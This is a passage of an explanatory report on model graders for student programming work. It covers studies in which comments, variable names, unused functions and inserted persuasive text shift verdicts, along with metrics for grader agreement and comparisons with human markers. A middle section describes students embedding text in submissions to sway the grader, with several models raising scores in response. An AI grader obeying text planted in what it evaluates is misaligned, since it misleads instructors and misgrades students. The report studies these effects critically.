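The comment "correct code" made all six models more lenient in all five languages but barely changed their overall accuracy. With the comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed broken Python programs 15 percentage points more often and failed working ones 19 points less often, so its overall accuracy rose slightly. The most extreme case was CodeLlama 34B, an older model specialised for code, which Moon and colleagues tested separately. It passed 79% of the broken Python programs without the comment and 98% with it.

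In one of their examples, the task is to find how many power strips with A sockets each are needed to turn one socket into at least B. The submitted program is broken because it prints 0 whenever B is smaller than A, but for A = 4 and B = 3 the answer should be 1. Without a comment, the model found this fault and rejected the program. With the comment "correct code" at the top, it again wrote that the output should be 1 but still passed the program. With a comment that credited a recognised authority, it wrote that the output should be 1 but did not mention that the program prints 0.

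Claims of expertise had much less effect than "correct code", even though the expert comments also promised that the code was right. Perhaps "correct code" looks more like an already assigned label because it matches the wording of the verdict, but this is only a conjecture. Comments that called the author a beginner had a clearer effect and made the models stricter in 95% of the comparisons. GPT-4o mini reacted strongly, and its false rejection rate in Python rose from 58% to 72%. A student who isn't trying to influence the grader could still lose marks on a working program by writing "my first attempt, may have mistakes".

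The false comments produced the largest shift towards rejection, an average of 15 points across the models. They were meant to describe the code inaccurately, but the published examples also criticise it. One reads, "Incorrectly assumes ship departures don't affect the final time calculation". The shift may come partly from this criticism. Outdated comments, which are more common in student work, might have a smaller effect.

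That example comes from a problem about moving a group of people through six cities. The correct program rounds a quotient up to a whole number, subtracts 1 and adds 5. After reading the false comments, the model rejected this formula and said the program should add 4 to the rounded quotient instead, which gives the same result. It made the same mistake when a comment said a novice had written the code, and again when the program contained an unused function.

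Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably harder to mislead. False comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy on each kind of program by an average of 21 points, compared with 12 for Llama 3.1 8B. But this comparison makes the small model look harder to mislead than it is. Even without the comments, it failed 88% of the working Python programs, so they could not make it much stricter.

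Comments can also mislead people. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether statements about a function's result were correct. Comments did not improve their accuracy overall. They were less accurate with vague comments than with exact ones, and more confident with vague comments than with none.

### Names and unused functions

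Replacing variable names with random letters made the models more lenient in 80% of the comparisons. Moon and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python code with random names of different lengths. One-letter names made the model slightly stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. The researchers suggest that long names may look sophisticated to the model.

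Alternatively, scrambled names may make the code harder to follow, so the model finds fewer faults and passes the program by default. The power-strip program offers some support for this. With normal names, the model identified the output of 0 as the fault, but with scrambled names it wrote that the program "correctly outputs 0". Neither explanation accounts for the results with one-letter names, the only names in this experiment that resemble what students write.

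A single unused function had no consistent effect, but several did. The researchers added up to eight working functions that the program never called, and again tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python:

| Unused functions | Broken code passed | Working code failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 39.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 55.1% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 53.4% | 10.7% |

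With eight functions, the programs were more than five times their original length, so the model may have favoured longer code. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity. Either way, a student who leaves several old helper functions in a file could benefit.

### Asking for test cases first

A natural remedy is to make the model check the program against examples. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases from the task description, each with an expected output. They did not run the tests but gave them to the model with the code and asked it to work out whether the program would pass.

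The effects became smaller but did not disappear. The comment "correct code" and random variable names each raised false acceptances by 7 points, down from 12. False comments raised false rejections by 3 points, down from 11.

The new prompt also lowered the model's overall accuracy on unaltered programs from 72% to 67%. The model passed fewer broken programs (30%, down from 37%) but failed far more working ones (36%, up from 20%). The researchers do not explain the drop in accuracy, but with this method the model can write a wrong expected output or make a mistake when it works through the code by hand.

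### Reading code and tracing it

To find the fault in the quiz-mark function, a grader has to trace it on a list with tied lowest marks. Reading the function's name and comment takes much less work and suggests what it does. Models may rely on such clues when tracing is difficult. This would explain many of the results above, but researchers have tested only parts of this explanation.

There is good evidence that names influence how a model interprets code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in one program with names from an unrelated one. The models' descriptions of the code then often shifted towards the unrelated program's purpose, whereas mere confusion should have produced errors in all directions. The shift persisted when the researchers changed the prompts or trained the models further.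 Names had less influence when the answer was plain from nearby code. The models were fairly old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and none of the tasks was grading. Shen and colleagues stress that using names is usually sensible, since most names are accurate.

Comments also interfere with tracing. In *CodeCrash* (2025), Lam, Huang and colleagues gave models a program and an input and asked for the output. GPT-4o was right 69% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 92% when it could work step by step. Misleading comments reduced these figures to about 55% and 87%. Telling GPT-4o to ignore the comments made almost no difference when it had to answer immediately. A simpler option for courses is to delete the comments before asking whether the code works.

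Poor tracing cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o could trace most short programs when it worked step by step, yet it still passed around 40% of the broken programs when Moon and colleagues asked it to reason before each verdict. A grader also has to choose an input that exposes the fault, and a model that tries only ordinary inputs can trace each one correctly and still pass broken code. This is probably a large part of the problem, but Moon and colleagues did not measure how often it happened.

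Newer models seem harder to mislead. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, had two Gemini models judge 32 physics simulations and a broken version of each. When the comments came from a different kind of simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, recognised only 25% of the valid programs, even though it could run them. Gemini 3.7 Flash was largely unaffected by misleading comments or meaningless names, and whenever it rejected a broken simulation, it identified at least one faulty line. The sample is small and all the faults were planted, and Berman and colleagues caution that the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to better reasoning alone.

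The best recent models can also trace short runs well. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 400 cases, most of them from difficult contest problems, without letting them run any code. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the final output correctly for 93% of the shorter runs and 77% of the longer ones. In one program, the short input took 5 passes through a loop and the long one took 1,002. Longer inputs also changed the calculations and the answers, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. The model correctly predicted the values of variables partway through a loop 65.5% of the time.

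Most faults in introductory exercises show up in a short trace. The quiz function, for example, returns 8 instead of 4 for the marks 0, 0 and 8. A strong 2026 model should be able to trace that easily if it tries a list with a tie. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that it often would, since GPT-5.5 could usually produce a failing input for a broken contest program.

This ability depends heavily on letting the model reason before it answers, which costs more. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the shorter runs fell from 93% to 46% with reasoning set to the minimum, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 91.5% to 19% with reasoning turned off. A platform that disables reasoning to save money may therefore be using a grader that often can't work out what a student's program does.

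## How is the gap between a score and correctness measured?

The experiments described so far used programs that researchers knew to be working or broken, so they could count the wrong verdicts. In studies of real courses, researchers often can't do this, because the grader returns a mark out of 100 and they have only a teacher's mark to compare it with. They instead report how well the two sets of marks agree. By the usual measures, a grader can agree almost perfectly with a teacher and still pass a large share of the code that should fail.

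### Four measures of agreement

Each measure starts from pairs of marks, one from the grader and one from a reference, usually a human marker.

*Correlation* measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the pairs of marks lie along a straight line. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the difference between the two marks, ignoring its direction. *Signed bias* is the average difference with the direction kept, so a positive bias means that the grader marks too high on average. *Quadratic weighted kappa* compares the squared differences with those expected from randomly shuffling the grader's marks among the students. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for shuffled marks. Squaring makes one error of 20 marks count as much as four errors of 10.

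The standard definition of kappa uses large tables of mark combinations, but Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, derived a much shorter form. In terms of averages and variances (a variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread), it amounts to:

kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of reference marks + variance of grader's marks + squared difference between the two averages)

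Covariance measures how much the two sets of marks rise and fall together. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, which is not affected by any difference between their averages.

Suppose that ten scripts deserve 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 80 marks, and the pass mark is 50. Four imaginary graders mark them:

| What the grader does | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | Weighted kappa | Failing scripts passed | Passing scripts failed |
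|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 to every mark | 1.00 | 20 | +20 | 0.62 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Takes 15 from every mark | 1.00 | 15 | −15 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Adds 15 below the pass mark, takes 15 above it | 0.57 | 15 | 0 | 0.44 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Marks exactly, but rounds 40 and 45 up to 50 | 0.98 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.98 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A grader that adds 20 marks to every script correlates perfectly with the correct marks because it preserves every gap between students. But if the pass mark is 50, it also passes every script worth 30 to 49. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* that correlation measures association rather than agreement.

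Signed bias has the opposite weakness. It is zero for the grader that squeezes marks towards the middle, even though each of its marks is wrong by 15. Errors can also cancel within one student's total, when a generous mark on one question offsets a harsh mark on another.

Mean absolute error prevents different students' errors from cancelling in this way, but it combines very different failures in one number. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a computer vision exam with 570 students, a model that gave 273 students zero on one question had a smaller mean error than a model that gave nobody zero on it.

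Kappa penalises both a shift and a squeeze, which is one reason it is popular. The grader that adds 20 to every mark still gets 0.62, which counts as "substantial" agreement on the scale in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a paper on essay marking. Its kappa also depends on how spread out the class's marks are. The ten marks above have a standard deviation of 18. If the standard deviation were 10, the same grader would get 0.33, and if it were 25, 0.76, though every mark would still be 20 too high. A kappa from one course is therefore a poor guide to another. Albatarni and Elsayed likewise show in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that kappa can be unstable or misleading, depending on the number of essays, the balance of scores and the range of the scale.

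None of the four measures depends on the pass mark. Raising a script's score from 45 to 50 turns a fail into a pass but adds only 25 to kappa's sum of squared errors, while raising a score from 70 to 90 adds 400 and the script still passes. The grader that rounds up near misses therefore has almost the highest correlation and by far the best error and kappa, even though it passes two of the five scripts that should fail.

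That grader would also meet the usual standards for automated scoring. According to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), testing programmes commonly accept a kappa or correlation of at least 0.70 and a difference between the average marks of less than 0.15 standard deviations. The rounding grader's averages differ by 0.08 standard deviations. The add-20 grader would fail, however, because its averages differ by 1.1 standard deviations.

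Casabianca and colleagues, at the testing organisation ETS, explore another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, which shows how much better the automated marks predict a script's "true score" than giving everyone the average. If the correct marks above are the true scores, the add-20 grader gets 1 − 400/330, or −0.21, so it does worse than a grader that gives every student 50. On one real test question, Casabianca and colleagues found a kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but a reduction of only 0.25. The new measure would have revealed a problem that the usual ones did not. But the rounding grader still gets 0.96. The "true score" here is also the average mark that human raters would give, which need not match what the program does when it runs.

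### High marks for faulty work

Correlation and mean absolute error can also rank real graders differently. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models graded student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, 0.74, but averaged 41 points lower on a 100-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had the lowest correlation, 0.46, but a mean absolute error of only 14 points.

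Opus would be better for ranking the projects, though Haiku's unadjusted marks are closer to the assistants'. A constant shift in marks is fairly easy to correct, because a few dozen human-marked scripts are enough to estimate it, but that correction would not make Haiku rank the projects well.

Haiku's small error is weak evidence that it can find faults. Alexander also took one finished project, made seven copies and put a different error into each. Every model graded each copy three times, with a record of what happened when the project's code ran. Haiku gave all the copies 100%, including one whose script generated random numbers and presented them as downloaded data. The other six models gave that copy zero, as the rubric requires for invented data.

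The other errors had little effect on the average mark across the seven models, which was 95% for the unchanged project and at least 90% for each of these copies. Some individual marks fell further. When the code left out a statistical adjustment that the paper still described, GPT-6 Sol's mark dropped from 92% to 77% and GPT-6 Luna's from 95% to 84%. But an error in the main finding lowered the average only to 92%. The rubric has 26 items, so a grader may notice a single fault and still deduct only a few marks. A mark of 92% might be a defensible use of the rubric, but a reader couldn't infer from it that the main finding was wrong.

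For code, it is more useful to ask whether a pass means that the program works. The answer depends on the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate, and the share of submitted programs that are broken.

### How many passes are wrong

Suppose 1,000 students each submit a program, 300 of the programs are broken, and the grader rejects 25% of the 700 working ones. The table shows the results at two false acceptance rates.

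| | 10% false acceptance | 40% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs passed | 525 | 525 |
| Broken programs passed | 30 | 120 |
| All passes | 555 | 645 |
| **Share of passes that are broken** | **5.4%** | **18.6%** |
| Working programs failed | 175 | 175 |
| All fails | 445 | 355 |
| **Share of fails that are working** | **39%** | **49%** |

When the grader passes 40% of broken programs, nearly one in five of the programs it passes is broken, and about half of the programs it fails work correctly. It gets 705 verdicts right, only five more than if it had passed every program.

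The share of passing programs that are broken depends on how many broken programs were submitted, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. With 40% false acceptance and 100 broken programs, 40 of 715 passes would be broken, or 5.6%. With 600 broken programs, 240 of 540 passes would be broken, or 44%. A grader that seems safe on an easy exercise, where most students succeed, can therefore pass many broken programs on a hard one. Its error rates would probably rise on the hard exercise as well.

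Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two kinds of error combine in the pass rate, which is often the only figure a course sees:

pass rate = share working × (1 − false rejection rate) + share broken × false acceptance rate

In the example, 70% of the programs work. The better grader passes 55.5% and the worse one 64.5%, so the worse grader's pass rate is closer to the true rate. Its extra false acceptances offset some of its false rejections.

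This can happen with real error rates too. When Moon and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Python contest submissions, it passed 36.9% of the broken programs and failed 15.3% of the working ones. At those rates, it would pass about 704 of these 1,000 programs, including 111 broken ones (16% of the passes). At GPT-5.5's rates on the easier contest problems (7% and 3%), it would pass 700, including 21 broken ones (3%). An instructor comparing only the pass rates would see almost no difference between the graders.

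### Working back from the pass rate

If the two error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate how many programs work:

share working = (pass rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

For the worse grader, this gives (0.645 − 0.40) / 0.35, or 0.70, which is correct. The same calculation corrects the better grader's 55.5%.

The denominator is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdict is unrelated to whether the code works. A small J makes the estimate fragile because dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. If chance moves the pass rate by 5 points, the estimate moves by about 8 points for the better grader (J = 0.65) and 14 for the worse one (J = 0.35). GPT-6 Astra passed 40% of the broken changes to open-source projects and 42% of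 the working ones, so its J there was only 0.02. A one-point error in its pass rate would move the estimate by 50 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking J and its margin of error before trusting a corrected figure, and warns against reusing error rates from another set of answers. In one test, a model judged two other models' answers to the same kind of biology questions, and its J was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. A grader's error rates measured on programs written by a language model, or by last year's class, could therefore be wrong for this year's students.

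Someone has to find out which programs in a sample work, by running them or checking them carefully. In an example by Lee and colleagues, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of right ones and has a pass rate of 30%. Estimating the true share of right answers to within a range of 10 percentage points takes about 200 checked answers, even if the grader scores an unlimited number. Checking that many is feasible for a large platform but a lot of work for a single course.

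The correction also applies only to the class as a whole. It can show that roughly 120 of 645 passes are wrong, but not which ones, so instructors cannot use it to correct individual grades.

### Measuring attempts to sway the grader

Students may also try to influence a grader. *The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting text meant to sway the grader into student programs in four languages, without changing what the programs did. It compared the scores nine models gave before and after. With one particularly effective version of the text, the share of scores that rose by more than 15 marks ranged from 29.5% to 97.1%, depending on the model.

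They proposed three measures. In the formulas below, "before" is the model's score for the original program and "after" is its score for the same program with the added text.

- **Probability of a large rise** = the share of programs for which after − before is more than 15.
- **Mean score divergence** = the average of after − before.
- **Severity index** = the average of *w* × (after − before), with each program's value capped at 100. The weight *w* is 3 if the score goes from below 50 to 50 or above, and 1 otherwise.

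The severity index reflects the idea that turning a fail into a pass does more harm than making a good mark better. Sahoo and colleagues illustrate all three measures with four programs:

| Program | Before | After | Rise | More than 15? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 | 10 | No | 10 |
| B | 30 | 90 | 60 | Yes | 100 (capped from 180) |
| C | 45 | 65 | 20 | Yes | 60 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 0 | No | 0 |
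| **Result** | | | | **0.5** | **42.5** |

The mean score divergence is (10 + 60 + 20 + 0) / 4, or 22.5. Program C's score rises twice as much as program A's, but it counts six times as much in the severity index because it crosses the pass mark.

The chosen weight of 3 and cap of 100 have some odd effects. A rise from 45 to 50 turns a fail into a pass but adds only 15 to the total, the same as a rise from 80 to 95. Any rise of 34 marks or more across the pass mark reaches the cap, so going from 30 to 64 counts the same as going from 0 to 100. A simple count of fails that became passes would be easier to interpret and could be reported alongside the index.

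Falling scores cause a bigger problem. The formula has no lower limit, so a program that drops from 70 to 30 contributes −40 and improves the index, even if the program works and now gets a failing score. This seems to have affected the results. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest severity index, 0.6, but 29.5% of its scores rose by more than 15 marks. Those rises alone should have pushed the index above 4.4, which means that many other scores must have fallen. The low index therefore does not show that GPT-5 Mini's scores were stable.

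Some of this movement may have been chance. Sahoo and colleagues used the 15-mark threshold and the models' most predictable setting to limit random variation, but grading the untouched programs twice and counting how often the score rises by more than 15 marks would check this directly. When Tonmoy and colleagues had models mark exam answers five times, with some randomness allowed, between 50% and 64% of the individual marks changed at least once, even though a standard reliability coefficient looked good (0.79 to 0.87).

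### Checking against code that has run

All three measures use the model's score for the untouched program as the reference. They measure how far the added text moved the score, but not how far either score was from correct. If a model gives a broken program 70 marks before and after the text is added, all three measures record no problem, although the model has passed broken code twice. If a model wrongly gives a working program 45 and then raises it to 95, the severity index records the worst possible outcome, although the second score is much closer to correct.

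The second case was probably common for at least one model. A score can rise by more than 15 only if it starts below 85. Llama 3.1 8B's scores rose that much for 97.1% of the programs, so it must have initially scored nearly all of them below 85. The sample was meant to represent ordinary student work, so some of the programs presumably worked. In tests by Moon and colleagues, the same model failed 88% of working Python programs. Some of the apparent damage may therefore have been working programs getting the higher scores they deserved.

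Sahoo and colleagues checked the reference by having human experts review 500 of the original scores, and the correlation was 0.92. But a grader that adds 20 marks to every score has a correlation of 1, so this figure cannot rule out that the original scores were consistently too high or too low. The average difference in marks would have been more informative.

They also argue that a high score for code that fails to compile is definite evidence of a grading failure. This test is sound, but it catches only one kind of broken code. The quiz function that drops every tied lowest mark runs without errors on most inputs.

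A better reference comes from running every program on a thorough test suite and recording whether it works. Suppose this showed that program C works and the other three are broken. With a pass mark of 50, the example would look quite different:

| Program | Before | After | When run | Severity | What the grader did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 | Broken | 10 | Passed broken code both times |
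| B | 30 | 90 | Broken | 100 | Began to pass broken code |
| C | 45 | 65 | Works | 60 | Stopped failing working code |
| D | 20 | 20 | Broken | 0 | Failed broken code both times |

The added text raises the false acceptance rate from 1 in 3 to 2 in 3 and lowers the false rejection rate from 1 in 1 to 0 in 1. Program A, which the severity index classifies as mild grade inflation, was already falsely accepted before the text was added. Program C, which the index classifies as serious, is a correct program that the grader had wrongly rejected and now accepts. Four programs are far too few to estimate real rates, but the same calculation works for thousands and separates the grader's ordinary errors from those the added text caused.

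A grader's total mark may not show whether it judged a program correct. The rubric in this study gave 10 marks for format, 30 for efficient use of time and memory, 30 for handling standard inputs and 30 for handling unusual ones. A fast, tidy program could earn 40 marks without being correct at all, and would then need only 10 of the 60 marks for correctness to reach the pass mark of 50. The comparison with test results should therefore use a separate verdict on correctness, or at least only the marks for correctness.

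Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their graders did not run the code, and they suggest that real systems should flag programs whose scores conflict with their test results. Test results are an imperfect reference because a test suite can miss faults, but they do not depend on the model whose reliability is in question.

### Are more capable models easier to sway?

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the models best at following instructions are the easiest to sway, because they obey text in a student's submission that they should treat only as evidence. They describe this as a kind of inverse scaling, in which models with greater general ability grade worse, but their results give this claim little support.

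The first column below shows how often scores rose by more than 15 marks with the particularly effective text. The second shows the average across all the texts tested, calculated from the reported differences.

| Model | One effective text | Average of all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.0% | 24.1% |
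| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 29.5% | 25.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and least capable of the nine models, did worst with the effective text. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest open model in the study, did nearly as badly, but GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times the size of Llama 3.1 8B, was among the least affected. DeepSeek scored highest on the severity index, at 51.0, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at 48.4.

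Across all the texts, scores rose less often for DeepSeek and Qwen3, the two largest open models, than for either small Llama model, which is, if anything, the opposite of the claimed pattern. GPT-5 has the highest average, but its two figures are identical, which suggests that it was tested on only the one effective text and that its average is not comparable with the others.

The explanations for individual models are also inconclusive. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini resisted because it was not capable enough to follow complicated instructions. But Llama 3.2 3B is much less capable, and its scores rose more than twice as often. They attribute the small open models' failures to limited capacity and the large models' failures to following instructions too readily, so their theory fits both good and bad results from a small model. Testing it would require models of several sizes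 from the same family, with similar training, and a reference based on running the code.

Results from other models and another kind of work also suggest there is no general rule. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) examined about 40,000 gradings of student and research papers. Similar attempts barely changed the scores from most of the frontier models they tested, but raised those from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

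## Do model graders agree with human markers?

Some model graders now agree with human markers more closely than the markers agree with each other, while others hardly agree with them at all. In a September 2026 study at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, the best model's marks differed from the human average by 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human markers differed by 2.61. In a pilot at UNSW Canberra in Australia, the correlation between model and human marks was slightly negative. Neither team compared the marks with a record of which programs worked, so these results don't show how often broken code passed.

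### How far apart are human markers?

The *human disagreement level* is the average difference between two people's marks for the same work. It is a natural standard for judging a model grader because a course that relies on one person's mark already accepts errors of roughly that size.

Human markers can disagree widely with each other. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer (2024) asked 28 people to mark 40 introductory Java assignments each. They worked in groups of four, and everyone in a group marked the same assignments with the same rubric. Agreement on correctness averaged 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation.

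Agreement also depends on who does the marking. At KAUST, ten fixed pairs of markers shared the marking of one exam. The average difference within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks out of 35, and on one script the two markers differed by 24.1 marks.

This standard is easier to meet when human markers are less consistent. If a course's markers agree with each other as little as Messer's volunteers did, a model could match that level of agreement and still be nearly useless.

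### Two exams and 333 configurations

Habibullah and colleagues used real exams from two KAUST courses. In the computer vision exam, 570 students wrote programs that classify images and label their regions, for up to 35 marks. In the machine learning exam, 1,038 students worked on regression, classification and neural networks, for up to about 65 marks. Two people independently marked every script, and the average of their marks was the reference. The researchers tried 333 combinations of model, prompt and settings.

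The standard prompt covered one question at a time. It contained the student's notebook, a model answer, the rubric, a list of the items that earn marks, and an instruction to be "strict but fair". The researchers removed all saved output from the notebooks, including plots and accuracy figures, and did not run any code. A language model therefore had to mark a program that trains a neural network without seeing whether the training had worked.

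The table shows the average error in marks with this neutral prompt. The last two models are open, so anyone can download and run them.

| Marker | Computer vision (out of 35) | Machine learning (out of about 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans, against each other | 2.61 | 5.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.64 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 3.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 4.37 |
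| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 7.53 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 8.03 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5.17 | 4.47 |

The researchers had turned off reasoning in the commercial models, so these results understate what those models can do. With reasoning on, Flash-Lite's error on the vision exam fell from 3.34 to 2.05.

Across the 17 open models, grading errors on the two exams were almost uncorrelated (correlation −0.07). For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the least accurate of these models on the vision exam but among the most accurate on the machine learning exam.

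Gemini 3 Flash made its largest errors on scripts worth less than 15 marks, where the human markers also disagreed more. If the pass mark were half of 35, the model would mark many of the scripts near it less accurately than its average suggests. Agreement on a whole exam can also be much higher than agreement on a single question. Flash-Lite's ranking of students on the vision exam had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ranking for the whole exam, but only 0.65 for the worst question. The single-question figure is more relevant to whether a student can write one particular program.

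### The model as a third marker

Comparing 1.64 with 2.61 overstates how well the model does relative to human markers. The model's error is measured against the average of two human marks, which cancels out some of their random errors, while each human is compared with only one other human. If the markers' errors are independent, equally large and roughly bell-shaped, a third person exactly as good as the other two would differ from their average by about 2.26 marks. GPT-5.5's error of 2.43 is below the human disagreement level of 2.61, but GPT-5.5 would not be better than that third person.

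Habibullah and colleagues therefore also used a fairer test, which treats the model as a third marker. For each student, with human marks A and B, they calculated:

d = (|model − A| + |model − B|) / 2 − |A − B|

If the humans give 24 and 30 and the model gives 28, the model's mark is 4 from one and 2 from the other, an average of 3. The human marks are 6 apart, so d is 3 − 6 = −3. If the model gives 20, its average distance is 7 and d is +1. A negative average d across the class means that the model's marks are, on average, closer to the humans' marks than the humans' marks are to each other.

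On the vision exam, Gemini 3 Flash (average −0.54) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.37) were both clearly better than another human marker. GPT-5.5 and Flash-Lite with reasoning were about as good as another human marker. Claude Opus 5 was worse (+1.13), mainly because its marks were about 3 too low.

The researchers caution that "better" here means more reliable, not more correct, because they had only the human marks to compare with. Suppose both markers miss a bug and give a program 11 out of 12. A model that also misses it and gives 11 gets a d of 0, the best possible result when the humans agree. A model that finds the bug and gives 7 gets a d of +4. When both markers miss a bug, the test therefore rates a model that catches it as worse than one that doesn't.

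Running the programs would show how often this happened. It would also show whether the models were right to deduct marks for code they said did not run, which the researchers did not check. They also did not measure how often models marked down valid but unusual solutions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often deducted marks because a student's variable names or order of layers differed from the model answer. When the researchers removed the model answer from the prompt, its error on the vision exam fell from 7.49 to 3.12, but its error on the machine learning exam almost didn't change.

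### How one instruction changed the marks

Instructors often adjust a grader by telling it to be stricter or more generous. Habibullah and colleagues tested the effect by replacing the "strict but fair" sentence with a short "strict" instruction. They called the model a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the lowest defensible score for incomplete or buggy work, and added: "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

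On the vision exam, this pushed 14 of the 17 open models out of the range the researchers considered usable, an average error below 8 marks out of 35. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave all or nearly all students zero. The table shows the average error with the neutral prompt and then with the strict one.

| Model | Computer vision (out of 35) | Machine learning (out of about 65) |
|---|---|---|
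| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 → 26.03 | 8.96 → 17.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 → 26.04 | 13.16 → 29.58 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 → 9.66 | 8.03 → 12.18 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 → 14.91 | 11.12 → 5.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.14 → 9.82 | 10.64 → 5.42 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 → 3.78 | 10.10 → 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 → 4.43 | 3.54 → 3.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 → 2.75 | 3.40 → 3.67 |

The errors came from the two sentences about withholding credit, and calling the model harsh had little effect by itself. When the researchers kept those sentences but described the assistant as fair, Mistral Small's error on the vision exam was still 25.05. The sentence about partial credit was enough on its own to stop both Mistral and Llama from grading. That sentence conflicts with a rubric that awards marks item by item, and it requires the model to act on whether the program runs, which the model could not observe.

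Some models returned a score of zero with an explanation that awarded marks. In one case, both human markers gave a student 12 out of 12 on the first question, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed items worth 10 marks in its explanation and then returned a score of 0. The researchers found such contradictions in 20% of this model's zeros on that question and in 43% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's.

Larger models were not reliably safer. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but its error rose from 5.66 to 21.02. The much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B stayed just inside the usable range. The commercial models all became harsher but kept grading.

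Two attempts to fix the prompt also had disappointing results. Asking for a separate decision on each rubric item left three of the four models tested outside the usable range. Having the model grade with both prompts and then resolve the differences worked better, but it only returned the marks to about the neutral prompt's level, at three times the cost.

### Over-marking and false passes

The strict instruction mainly risks giving marks that are too low to students whose code works. On the machine learning exam, however, 15 of the 17 open models marked too high with the neutral prompt, by between 1.5 and 14.9 marks on average. Seven of these became more accurate with the strict instruction because it offset some of their over-marking.

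The next table shows the average difference from the human marks on that exam, including results with a "lenient" instruction. The human average was about 30 marks.

| Model | Strict | Neutral | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −17.2 | +8.2 | +15.4 |
| GLM-4-32B | −10.7 | +7.3 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.7 | +10.3 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | +3.3 | +9.5 | +15.3 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −7.8 | +6.0 | +17.8 |
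| GPT-5.5 | −1.4 | +1.2 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | +1.2 | +3.5 |

These differences could pass students who should fail. The study does not give a pass mark, so this rough calculation assumes one of 32.5, half of 65. The reported results imply a standard deviation of about 14 for the human marks. If those marks were roughly bell-shaped, about 58% of the class would fail. A grader that added 10 marks to every script would pass everyone with a human mark of at least 22.5. It would wrongly pass about 27% of the class, nearly half of the students who should have failed. Adding 1.2 marks would wrongly pass about 3% of the class, and adding 5.8 about 16%.

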